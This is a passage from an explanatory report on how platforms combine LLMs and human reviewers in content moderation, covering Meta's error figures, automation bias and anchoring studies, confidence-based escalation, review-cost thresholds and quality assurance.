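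Missed violations enter the data in a similar way. When an LLM closes a case by itself, the platform records the post as harmless, and no reviewer corrects the label. Appeals correct some wrongful removals, but only for users who appeal.

A model trained on human rulings also learns the reviewers' mistakes, so keeping LLMs out would not break the loop. It helps to collect fresh labels from people who have not seen the model's suggestion, and to record which labels began as suggestions that a reviewer accepted. Aswad and colleagues similarly urge companies to audit their LLMs regularly on actual performance, so that people can take part in retraining them.

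### How often Meta's removals are wrong

Meta publishes the best-known precision figures for a large platform. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, the averages were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to its latest enforcement report. Instagram improved noticeably, but about one in eleven removals on Facebook was still a mistake.

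Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company calculates such numbers. Staff sample content that Meta has acted on, and people label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. The measurement covers "the majority" of enforcement actions, and Meta says it is working to extend it.

Like Meta's estimate for December 2024, these figures combine every method of removal. If LLMs made half the removals with 95% precision and other methods made the rest with 87%, the overall precision would be 91%. It would also be 91% if the two rates were swapped.

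Precision can also rise because a platform leaves more doubtful posts up. Meta has moved in that direction since January 2025, when it announced steps to allow more speech, and it credits its lower error rate partly to a more targeted use of automation. If Meta had only become more lenient, the prevalence of violating content should have risen. Meta says prevalence has stayed level in most areas, which is some evidence against that explanation. The prevalence of graphic violence rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events.

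Even a low error rate affects many people at high volume. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, a combined total of over half a million a day. Nightingale writes for the Post Millennial, a partisan outlet, but the numbers are consistent with Meta's statement that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of hundreds of billions of items.

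### Meta's comparison with human reviewers

Meta also claims that its newer AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. The largest improvement it reports comes from early tests on adult sexual solicitation, described in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The AI systems found more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. In another test, an AI tool stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught.

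The overall figures are more modest. In Meta's tests since March 2026, LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations, according to the Financial Times, as reported by The Decoder and heise online. At that rate, LLMs would misjudge 8,700 cases for every 10,000 that human reviewers misjudge.

That would be a real gain, and both results favour the LLMs, which did not lower their error rate by letting more violations through. But the company ran the tests itself. Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, points out that there is no independent verification, and that the published accounts don't include the definition of an error or the languages tested.

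Meta employees describe the change very differently. On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published anonymous interviews with several of them, which Infobae summarises. They said Meta had cut some moderation teams to half or a third of their former size, and one spoke of "skeleton teams". In their account, the automated systems often misunderstand context, especially in languages other than English, and delete material that should stay up. Because AI works much faster than people, each fault reaches more users. They also said it had become much harder to find someone who could reverse a decision, even for users who know somebody at the company.

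Meta answered by repeating the 13% and 10% figures and added that users can appeal. It also rejected as unfounded the suggestion that it enforces its rules according to people's politics.

Both accounts could be accurate if English cases dominate the average. Suppose nine cases in ten are in English and human reviewers are equally accurate in every language. If LLMs make 20% fewer errors than the reviewers in English and 50% more in other languages, total errors fall by 13%. An employee who handles complaints in Portuguese or Turkish would see the work get worse while the company's dashboard showed an improvement.

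Neither side offers enough evidence to settle the matter. The employees know the systems from inside but give no error rates, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs to a new system may judge it harshly. Meta has the data but also has a strong commercial interest in the result. It could answer the main complaint by publishing separate error rates for people and LLMs in each language and policy area, along with the size of each test.

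### What counts of suspected censorship can show

Some coverage of the Guardian's article combines what the employees said with figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that records restrictions on accounts that cover subjects such as abortion and sexual health. Several reports say the group counted 657 takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first six months of 2026. Infobae, relying on the website Tech Times's description of the group's report, says there were 657 across all platforms, in 44 countries, including 514 on Meta's.

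The second version is more likely to be right. It divides the total by platform, and 514 is 78% of 657, which matches the share Infobae gives. A journalist could also easily shorten "657 incidents, mostly on Meta" to "657 on Meta", while the opposite error would require someone to invent the smaller number. However, the evidence for 514 is still second-hand.

The choice affects how steep the increase looks. Infobae gives 210 incidents on Meta for the whole of 2025, so 514 in half a year is about five times the previous rate, and 657 would be more than six times. The baseline is also uncertain. Cooperativa's *Más de 50 organizaciones denuncian ola de censura en plataformas de Meta* (2025) gives the same 210, against 81 in 2024, but it appeared two weeks before the year ended, counts severe restrictions as well as removals, and doesn't say clearly that all 210 were on Meta.

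Whichever figure is correct, it cannot show that LLMs caused the increase. The group counts the incidents it documents, so the number rises when more people hear of the group and contact it. A change in policy, organised reporting by opponents or an older classifier could also lead to more restrictions. A cluster of similar accounts is equally consistent with a single faulty prompt and a coordinated campaign of reports.

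Not every incident is a mistake, either. Repro Uncensored is not a neutral judge of whether an account broke the rules, because it campaigns on these issues and uses legal action to hold technology companies to account (CIVICUS LENS, *SOCIAL MEDIA*, 2026). But some restrictions clearly were wrong. During the wave of suspensions that began in October 2025, Meta told reporters that it had already restored more than half of the accounts in question and that some suspensions had been errors, according to Cooperativa.

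## What human reviewers catch and miss

If the invented platform follows its LLM's recommendations without review, about 11,500 of its 100,000 daily cases will contain an error in the summary, the policy area or the suggested action. Reviewers who have the authority to reject a recommendation can correct these errors by using information that the model didn't have or didn't use. In the teacher's case, the summary omitted her condemnation of the threat, but a reviewer who opens the original post can read it. Reviewers may also know that an alarming phrase is a local football chant, or find a news report about an incident that the case file doesn't mention.

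*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how often context matters. Google researchers on the team rechecked 100 comments that the company's trained raters had found harmless, and couldn't tell from the text alone whether 15 of them were harmful. One comment, "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", could have been a threat of violence or a remark about a video game. The trained raters could also see the page and the rest of the conversation.

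### Errors that reviewers remove and add

If people review all 100,000 cases and catch and fully correct 70% of the faulty ones, about 3,450 faulty cases remain. If they catch and correct only 40%, about 6,900 remain. Reviewers will also overturn some recommendations that were right. Because about 88,500 cases are sound, wrongly overturning even a small percentage of them adds many errors.

| Faulty cases caught | Sound cases wrongly overturned | Faulty cases left | New errors | Total errors |
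|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 3,450 | 1,770 | 5,220 |
| 40% | 2% | 6,900 | 1,770 | 8,670 |
| 40% | 6% | 6,900 | 5,310 | 12,210 |

In the last row, the platform would make fewer errors without reviewers. Its managers might not notice, because they could truthfully report that reviewers correct 4,600 faulty cases a day.

### Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Automation bias can stop a reviewer from looking at the evidence, but it can also affect a reviewer who has looked. A reviewer might read the teacher's sentence that nobody should have to put up with this, and still accept "threats" as the policy area because they assume the model took it into account.

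A related problem is anchoring, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described as the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards an initial number, even when that number carries no information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that people start from the number they can see and adjust too little. Suppose the LLM suggests a 30-day suspension for an insult. The reviewer considers this too harsh and reduces it to seven days, but would have given only a warning without the suggestion. The platform's records would count this as a successful correction, although the suggestion still made the penalty heavier.

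Time pressure strengthens both effects, since a reviewer with 72 seconds per case has little time to form their own view. Performance targets can do the same. If the platform grades reviewers on how often their decisions match their colleagues', and most colleagues accept the recommendation, a reviewer who correctly changes 10% of recommendations will look less reliable than one who changes none.

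### How suggestions change people's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how strongly an LLM's suggestions influence people. The researchers hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy and housing affordability. In the main experiment, five workers labelled each of 200 New York excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

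Without suggestions, the workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect. Workers who saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B chose 65% of them.

Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt on their own and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggested labels, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the labels were. Workers who saw the labels felt more confident in their answers. They did about as well as the others on simple comprehension checks, so they were apparently still reading the excerpts.

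GPT-4's suggestions could change how common a concern appeared to be in the conversations. Without suggestions, the workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts. With suggestions listed below the text, they found it in 19. GPT-4 also seemed more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against the assisted labels. Its average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons.

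The task was subjective, so the higher agreement does not prove that workers made more mistakes. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes they had overlooked. The workers were also not experts, and trained moderators might resist suggestions better. But the experiment gives a strong reason not to treat a high approval rate as evidence of accuracy, because the same suggestions matched 40% of people's choices when people had not seen them first and more than 80% when they had.

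### Explanations that persuade

Many moderation tools also give a reason for each recommendation. Kath and colleagues warn that moderators often accept wrong explanations as logical because LLM text is fluent. Their survey cites *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023), but that paper's results support a narrower claim.

Wang's team had GPT-3, a much older model than those in use now, write two explanations for each of 100 tweets, one for why it was hateful and one for why it was not. One of the two always supported the wrong answer. The team recruited 2,400 people in the United States through crowdwork sites. Some rated how hateful the tweets were on a scale from 1 to 5 without reading an explanation, and others did so after reading one or both.

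The average score for non-hateful tweets rose from 3.16 without an explanation to 3.64 when people read a short argument that the tweets were hateful. The average for hateful tweets fell from 3.96 to 3.57 when people read a short argument that they were not. Wang and colleagues report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets overall.

That 20% probably includes some ordinary disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of three people who had read an explanation disagreed with the majority of three other people who hadn't. The original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets, so a new group of three might have reached a different majority on some of them even without an explanation.

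The participants were also not moderators. They rated how fluent the explanations were, but the experiment did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same argument, so it can't show that fluency caused the errors. It does show that a one-sided argument can change how ordinary people judge a tweet, even when the argument is wrong. An LLM that recommends "threats" as the policy area and then justifies its choice gives the reviewer the same kind of one-sided argument.

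Average ratings barely changed when people read arguments for both sides, but many tweets still received a different label when the arguments were short. Longer, step-by-step arguments for both sides led to fewer misclassifications, but they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end. At 240 words a minute, reading 173 words takes about 43 seconds, more than half of the 72 seconds available for a case on the invented platform.

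### Google's tests of five arrangements

Thomas and colleagues studied the question with a real platform's data and staff. They used 50,000 English comments that Google's raters had judged, mostly from August to October 2023. The raters had found 10,000 comments that broke rules in each of four areas (hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation) and 10,000 that broke no rule. The LLMs were two versions of PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023. The models were already old when Thomas and colleagues presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems, but the five ways of combining a model with human judgement are still useful.

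| Arrangement | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the queue | Removes clearly harmless comments before people see them | Removed 54.5% to 98.2% of harmless comments while keeping 99% of violations |
| Speed up clear violations | Acts without review, or moves the comment to the front of the queue | Picked out 48.8% to 99.7% of violations at 95% precision |
| Decide alone | Judges every comment without a person | Agreed with the raters on 90.1% to 98.2% of comments |
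| Check human decisions | Judges the same comment as a person, and more people settle any disagreement | Disagreed with the raters on 7.4% of comments |
| Assist the reviewer | Highlights the words that may break a rule | Raised raters' recall by 9 percentage points and precision by 11 |

The ranges cover the four kinds of violation. Election misinformation was the easiest for the model, and no setting reached 99% precision on hate speech or harassment. The first four results come from simulated queues in which half the comments were violations, with the raters' labels taken as correct.

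The researchers then examined 400 comments on which the model and the raters had disagreed. They sided with the rater on 192 and the model on 169, and lacked the context to decide the other 39. On hate speech, they sided with the model slightly more often. The model flagged "88", a Nazi code, in a comment that the rater may have misunderstood, but it missed a probable slur disguised as "knickers". The model and the raters are equally accurate on comments where they agree, so any difference in accuracy must come from their disagreements. The nearly even split therefore suggests that their overall accuracy was similar. However, the researchers were not trained raters, and their judgements may have been wrong.

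Thomas and colleagues also ran two trials on a live queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies. About 90% of the reports were about harmless content. In one trial, the LLM judged 2,700 items over 30 days without affecting any decision. At a setting that kept 95.1% of the violations, it could have removed 41.5% of the queue. If about 270 of the items were violations, it would have removed roughly 13 of them before a human reviewer saw them.

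The other trial produced the gains in recall and precision. Raters who had volunteered worked for two weeks with the LLM's keywords highlighted in the original text, and the researchers compared their accuracy with their own accuracy in the two weeks before. Each period covered more than 500 items. The highlights did not significantly change how long reviews took.

This evidence is encouraging because it comes from real moderators working on real cases. But no control group worked without highlights during the same two weeks, so easier cases or extra practice could explain part of the gain. Volunteers may also benefit more than reluctant colleagues would. Highlights may have worked well because they kept the raters' attention on the original text and left the decision to them, although the trial did not compare highlights with a suggested label.

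### Experiments with wrong and biased advice

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, gave people wrong advice to test which kind of assistance did the least damage. Their 450 participants acted as users reporting illegal posts under German criminal law. Each saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, chose the legal provision that applied and explained why. One group had no help, another received a single suggested provision with a short reason, and a third could read arguments for and against several provisions.

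In the two groups with assistance, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. Some of the planted errors were close to the right answer, such as citing the provision on incitement instead of the one on hate speech. Others were too broad or unrelated to the post.

When the AI was wrong, people who read arguments for and against several provisions chose the correct one more often than people who received a single suggestion. Their mistakes also tended to be closer to the right answer. The advantage was clearest for planted errors that were nearly right or too broad, which are probably the hardest for a reviewer to notice. A single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct. But it did not improve people's written reasons, and could make them worse than those of people who had no help.

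These participants were reporting posts, and a professional reviewer who handles hundreds of cases a day might skip the longer arguments. The comparison is still more informative for moderation than a test in which the AI is always right, because reviewers are there to catch errors.

Advice can also correct people's own biases. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 participants judged real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Participants working alone tended to favour the business, usually the more powerful side, when it used certain tactics. Suggestions weakened or removed most of these biases, but made one worse and introduced another.

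The participants thought the suggestions came from AI, but Li and colleagues had prepared them from real moderators' judgements and made sure they were high quality. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to good advice labelled as AI, and an LLM's own suggestions might have reduced bias less. Even good advice had mixed effects, so a platform should measure each kind of bias separately instead of relying on an average.

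### People are also poor at moderation

Dave Willner, who was on Facebook's original team of moderators, argues that platforms moderate badly mainly because people are bad at sorting content by rules. In a talk transcribed in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024), he says that few people can apply a rulebook of more than five or six pages while making a thousand decisions a day. Moderators get tired and bored, and they rely on a rough memory of the rules that is good enough to satisfy their boss. They usually can't say the next day why they made a decision. Many also leave before they become experts, and Willner puts the average stay on Airbnb's outsourced safety teams at about nine months.

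Facebook asked 12 full-time employees, who had been reporting child sexual abuse material for a year, to decide separately which items to report to the authorities. Willner recalls that they agreed only about 40% of the time.

Willner gives the figure from memory and does not define agreement. He probably meant that all 12 employees gave the same answer on 40% of the items. The figure can't be the average rate at which two of them agreed, because with 12 people and two possible answers that rate is at least 45%, even if every item splits the group six to six. If each person independently gave the usual answer about 93% of the time, all 12 would agree on roughly 40% of items. The employees may therefore have been much more consistent individually than the figure suggests, although a 7% error rate would still be serious when the decision is whether to report someone to the authorities.

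Other evidence points to frequent disagreement. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which people prone to thinking badly of themselves labelled significantly more messages as harmful than others did. Thomas and colleagues rechecked the 100 comments that Google's raters had cleared and thought eight may have broken a rule. Willner's argument is consistent with Meta's claim that its LLMs make fewer errors than its reviewers.

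However, a reviewer can be useful without being more accurate than the model. As with a second model, the benefit depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose a person and an LLM separately judge the same 100,000 cases, and each gets 11,500 wrong. If the person also gets half of the LLM's 11,500 wrong, they will be right on the other 5,750, and those disagreements will alert the platform to possible errors.

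This benefit depends on the reviewer judging independently. A reviewer who sees the recommendation first and accepts it will repeat many of the LLM's errors, even if they would have made different ones alone. Willner also mentions a case in which an LLM's reasoning changed his mind. He may well have been right to change it, but people in the experiment by Wang and colleagues also changed their minds when the reasoning was wrong.

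### Designing the review screen

A platform can preserve independent judgement by hiding the recommendation until the reviewer has chosen a policy area and an action. The platform closes the case if the two answers match and sends it to another person to decide if they differ, because asking the original reviewer to reconsider could let the recommendation influence them. Thomas and colleagues used an LLM to check human decisions in a similar way. At their disagreement rate of 7.4%, the invented platform would need 7,400 extra reviews a day.

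There is a good argument for hiding the LLM's recommendation until reviewers have judged the case themselves, since people can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen. But none of the experiments described here compared this order with the usual one in professional moderation, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The main drawback is that reviewers have to judge every case from the beginning, so the LLM no longer saves them much work.

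A less demanding design shows the original evidence before the summary and recommendation, without requiring a separate decision. The reviewer would first see the teacher's whole post, including her condemnation. This should help reviewers notice what the summary omits. It will work less well for a thread of 300 comments, because reviewers are likely to skip most of it. For long threads, the screen could open with the reported comment and a few comments on either side of it, with the rest one click away.

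The value of adding a second reviewer also depends on how independent their judgement is from the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewer catches 40% of the 11,500 faulty cases, which leaves 6,900. A second reviewer who catches 40% of those would leave 4,140, but one who has read the same misleading summary and catches only 20% would leave 5,520.

Two reviewers who have seen the same recommendation may also agree because of it. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. Their agreement was then weaker evidence that a label was right, because they had all received the same hint. The second reviewer should therefore see neither the recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision.

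Using another LLM as the second reviewer doesn't avoid anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports that seven of eight models gave lower scores when their prompts included information from an earlier evaluation, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models. The platform should withhold earlier decisions from an LLM reviewer as well.

On the invented platform, reviewers have to type a reason only when they change a recommendation, which makes agreeing quicker. Requiring a reason either way removes that incentive to agree, but reviewers may then paste a stock phrase such as "violates policy" into every case. If an LLM drafts the reasons, reviewers can approve those without reading them too.

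Short factual questions are harder to answer without looking at the post. The screen could reuse questions from the summary form, such as who wrote the threatening words and what the poster said about them. The reviewer should answer before seeing the recommendation, since the single suggestions that Sekwenz and colleagues tested could make people's written reasons worse. If the questions take ten seconds per case, a reviewer with 400 cases would need about 67 more minutes per shift, so the platform would have to lower the daily target or ask the questions only in cases where a mistake could do serious harm. In the teacher's case, a reviewer who answers that somebody else wrote the words and the teacher condemned them has already found the exception that allows her post.

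## Choosing which cases a person must decide

A reviewer might need three minutes per case to read the original post, answer factual questions about it and decide before seeing the LLM's recommendation. At that pace, the invented platform's 100,000 daily cases would take 625 eight-hour shifts a day. Most platforms would not pay for that, so they let software decide some cases and escalate others. Escalation means sending a case to a person, or to a more expert person, before the platform acts.

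A platform can escalate cases to a person based on the LLM's confidence, for example when its confidence in a recommendation is below 90%. It can also escalate by severity, so that a person decides every account closure, or by type of case, such as cases in a language where the LLM has performed poorly in tests.

Suppose the LLM gives a 96% probability that the teacher's post is a threat and suggests removing it and adding a strike. If the platform escalates only uncertain cases and account closures, it will remove her post without review. A rule that escalates every post with threatening words inside quotation marks would send it to a person, but staff would write that rule only if they already knew that the LLM misclassifies such posts.

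### When confidence matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 recommendations made with 90% confidence, about 900 should be correct. If only 750 are correct, the model is overconfident, and a platform that skips review for these cases will make 250 mistakes where it expected 100.

There are two common ways to get a confidence score from an LLM. Some developers let customers read the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. Customers can also prompt the model to write a confidence score, but that score is generated text like the rest of its answer.

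Both figures depend on what the model received. If the summary omits the teacher's condemnation, 96% confidence may be reasonable given the summary but badly wrong for the original post. High confidence in the policy area also doesn't mean that the suggested penalty is right.

*Safety-Flag* found that all six general-purpose LLMs it tested were overconfident. It also tested temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the logarithm of the odds between "flag" and "do not flag" by a number fitted on test cases. The divisor was about 9 for Llama 3.1 8B, which turns 99% confidence into about 62%, and 2.7 for OLMo 2 7B, which turns 99% into about 85%. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between a third and a sixth of its original size.

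Temperature scaling doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, and escalation depends on that ranking. Gemma 2 9B's error rate was 17.3% across all cases, and it fell to 8.4% when people took over the half in which the model was least confident. OLMo's fell only from about 32% to 24.7%, even though OLMo had the smallest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking. A model's confidence can be roughly right on average and still be a poor guide to which of its decisions are wrong.

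These were mostly small, older models. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) asked 14 frontier models how likely each of 56 comments was to be toxic. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably, but it shows that frontier models still have this problem.

### A rule for when review is worth its cost

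Suppose a model's recommendation has a chance *p* of being wrong, and a wrong action costs *C*. Without review, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. Review costs *c* and leaves a chance *h* that the final decision is wrong, so the expected cost with review is *h* × *C* + *c*. Review is worthwhile when it lowers the total:

(*p* − *h*) × *C* > *c*

Dividing by *C* and moving *h* to the other side gives a threshold for the model's chance of error, *p* > *h* + *c*/*C*. If reviewers end up wrong in 2% of cases and a review costs one unit, the thresholds are:

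| Suggested action | Cost if wrong | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a post | 10 | 12% |
| Suspend an account for 30 days | 100 | 3% |
| Close an account | 1,000 | 2.1% |

The figures are invented, but they show why using one cut-off for every action is a bad idea. In this example, a 5% chance of error is acceptable for removing a post but far too high for closing an account.

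The threshold never falls below *h*, however much is at stake, because a reviewer who errs more often than the model makes the outcome worse. Better review therefore matters a lot for severe actions. If more careful work reduced *h* to 0.5%, the threshold for closing an account would fall to 0.6%.

The rule assumes that *p* comes from a model calibrated on similar cases, and that *h* is the same for every case. In practice, reviewers may also misjudge the posts that the model gets wrong, and they often accept wrong recommendations. If they catch only 40% of the model's errors and add none of their own, the threshold for a removal rises from 12% to 25%. The rule also assumes that a reviewer is available immediately and that every mistake about an action is equally serious.

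The platform pays for the review, but a user whose account is wrongly closed bears most of the loss. Suppose a wrongful closure costs the user 990 units and the platform 10 in lost advertising. If the platform counts only its own loss, its threshold rises from 2.1% to 12%, and it will close accounts without review even when there is an 8% chance that the closure is wrong.

*C* also has to include the cost of wrongly doing nothing. Recommending "no violation" for the man's note involves no severe action, but a mistake could leave the teacher's colleague in danger. Yadav calculates the expected cost of leaving a comment up and of removing it, then takes the lower figure as the cost of deciding automatically. His example shows that the most uncertain case is not always the one that most needs a person. A missed violation costs 5, a wrongful removal 1 and a review 0.5. If a comment has a 50%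 chance of being a violation, removing it automatically has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as review, so review has no advantage. At a 15% chance, the better automatic choice is to leave the comment up, but its expected cost is 0.75, so review is worthwhile.

### Predicting a model's errors with a second model

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to estimate whether an LLM's answer was wrong. Most of them work at Zefr, which assesses whether content is suitable for advertisers.

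The LLM first answers whether a post falls into a category by choosing "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The system then collects three kinds of signal:

- the probabilities of the possible answers, including the highest one, the gap between the top two and how widely the probability is spread
- the confidence that the LLM writes down, from 0 to 100 and as a band from "very low" to "very high"
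- whether the LLM chose one of the two "inconclusive" answers

Ridge regression, a simple statistical model, is fitted to cases with known answers and combines these signals into a probability that the LLM is right. A case goes to a person if this probability falls below a cut-off chosen to minimise costs. Signals from step-by-step reasoning were also tested but left out because reasoning made the LLMs more confident without improving their calibration.

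The study tested nine LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and seven of them on 1,680 English texts from an OpenAI dataset. Each baseline used a single signal, such as the highest probability or the gap between the top two probabilities. With GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the best baseline ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 93% for the second model. On the videos, the second model gave clear gains for some LLMs and none for others.

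Bachar and colleagues overstate the savings from the second model because their formula credits each caught error twice, first by leaving it out of the missed errors and then by subtracting its cost. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, they report a cost of $38 with the second model, compared with $132 for the best baseline and $127 for trusting the LLM every time. If only the reviews and the missed errors are counted, the second model costs about $123 and the best baseline about $219. The second model is still much better than the baseline, but it saves only about $4 compared with having no review.

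The saving is small because reviews were expensive relative to errors. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so even a perfect reviewer saves money only when the LLM is more than 64% likely to be wrong. The reported costs imply that about 100 of the 148 escalated cases (68%) were errors, just above that threshold. The cost of an error covered only the business lost when dissatisfied customers leave, not harm to the person whose post the platform removes. If an error cost 1,000 times as much as a review, as in the account-closure example, the 50 or so errors that nobody reviewed would account for most of the total cost.

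The "inconclusive" answers may be useful whatever the prices, because a case with missing evidence can go to a senior reviewer, and one that the rules don't cover can go to the people who write the rules.

### Easy and hard cases

Platforms can also escalate by how difficult a case is for anyone to judge. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that accuracy is the right goal only for easy cases, where the answer is clear and users mainly want it quickly. He considers a case hard if it meets any of four conditions:

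- The facts or context are complicated. "Cheesehead" is a friendly name for an American football fan but may be an old slur to a Dutch reader.
- The rule is vague, for example because it bans "support" for a dangerous person without defining support.
- Several rules conflict. The famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam falls under a ban on child nudity, but it also has historical and news value.
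- Applying the rule's wording would defeat its purpose or violate a more important principle.

Reasonable people disagree about hard cases, so Huang thinks a good explanation and a chance for users to take part matter more than finding one correct answer. He proposes that older classifiers decide easy categories, such as pirated material and child abuse images. An LLM would screen harder categories, such as hate speech, and send uncertain cases to people. People would also decide appeals, and experts would take cases that remained disputed or were especially important.

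This saves expert time for questions that need judgement, but the screening is seriously weakened when the LLM is confident but wrong. A person who reads all of the teacher's post can judge it easily, but an LLM that is 96% sure it is a threat also classes it as easy. Huang acknowledges that LLMs tend to be overconfident and that their uncertainty may not match human disagreement, and he calls for better measurements.

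Yadav tested this mismatch on 142,658 comments, using the share of human raters who had called each one toxic. The model, a cheap commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text, was as confident about comments that divided the raters as about the rest. It gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic, though only 30% of raters called it toxic. Asking six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and measuring how uncertain the answers were predicted human disagreement much better. The advantage disappeared on hate speech from another platform, and escalating by this measure reduced the harm from errors no more than escalating at random. A platform that wants people both to settle contested questions and to catch harmful mistakes may therefore need a different signal for each.

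Recurring errors are an even bigger problem for screening by confidence. If a faulty prompt makes the LLM remove 1,000 posts like the teacher's in a day, each with 97% confidence, reviewers see none of them, so the share of recommendations that reviewers overturn stays the same. Staff may learn of the fault only from appeals or from random audits of cases that skipped review.

Mistakes can do severe harm even in a category that is usually clear, such as child abuse images. Software may reliably match a known illegal image, but if an image classifier mistakes a family photograph for abuse, an innocent person can lose their account and be reported to the police.

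### Reviewing every severe action

The simplest protection is to have a person decide every account closure and every report to the authorities, however confident the model is. The 2.1% threshold for closures is so low that a platform would struggle to tell whether a model's error rate is above or below it. A sample of 100 closures would contain about one mistake if the error rate were 1% and three if it were 3%, and chance could easily account for the difference. Severe actions are also fairly rare. If the invented platform proposes 500 closures a day and reviewers spend ten minutes on each, it needs 11 reviewers.

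If reviewers can only block account closures that the model suggests, they cannot create new wrongful closures, even if they are wrong 2% of the time and the model only 1%. The best objection to review is that such reviewers would make the model's results worse, but their 2% includes both approving wrongful closures and rejecting justified ones. Rejecting justified closures will let some real offenders keep their accounts, which is serious when they threaten or exploit people, but the platform can still restrict those accounts in other ways.

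The reviewer also needs to check any earlier strikes that led to the closure, since software may have added them without review.

Meta's commitment to have people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts does not guarantee human review to someone who never appeals.

### When the queue overflows

Every escalation rule depends on having enough reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a common arrangement in which software removes posts above one harm score, leaves up those below another and sends the rest to people. The paper argues that fixed cut-offs work badly because the numbers of posts and available reviewers change over time.

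Suppose the invented platform has 25 reviewers who can each handle 400 cases a day, and its cut-offs normally escalate 10,000 cases a day. After a violent news event, that rises to 15,000. Within four days, 20,000 cases are waiting, which is two days of work. Managers could tell reviewers to go faster, but clearing 15,000 cases a day would leave 48 seconds per case instead of 72. They could let the software carry out its recommendation when a case has waited too long, but then some cases would get no human review on the busiest days. They could also close old cases without action, but that would leave real threats up.

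Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to a person only if the expected benefit of the review outweighs the delay it causes for other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the same post might get a review on a quiet day but not on a busy one. They also point out that a kind of post that is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful may deserve more of reviewers' time than one that is always borderline.

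Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations, and they assume that reviewers always recognise harm correctly. They also modelled machine-learning classifiers in general, not LLMs. But their idea is easy to include in the rule for review by adding the cost of delay to *c*. If a crowded queue doubles the cost of a review from one unit to two, the review threshold rises from 12% to 22% for removing a post, but only from 2.1% to 2.2% for closing an account. A busy platform should therefore stop reviewing many ordinary removals and keep reviewing nearly all the closures it reviewed before.

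The same calculation can set the order of the queue. With *h* at 2%, reviewing a removal that has a 50% chance of being wrong saves an expected 4.8 units, before subtracting the cost of the review. Reviewing a closure with a 5% chance of being wrong saves an expected 30 units, so the closure should come first even though the model's confidence in it is far higher.

If a severe case still can't reach a person in time, the platform can take a temporary step, such as hiding the post or stopping the account from posting. This limits the harm from a real threat without making an innocent user's loss permanent. The step needs a deadline, because a restriction that lasts until somebody has time to review it could go on for months.

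## Quality assurance before and after action is taken

If a platform escalates only uncertain cases, no reviewer will see the teacher's post, because the LLM labelled it a threat with 96% confidence. Quality assurance (QA) gives the platform another chance to notice such mistakes. Staff sample decisions, whether or not anyone has doubted them, and check each one against a trusted standard. They should start before the LLM affects any user and continue while it runs, because prompts, models and users' behaviour change.

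### Building a gold set

The usual standard is a gold set, a collection of cases that policy experts have labelled. For the teacher's case, they would record the facts a summary must include, the right policy area ("no violation") and the right action (none).

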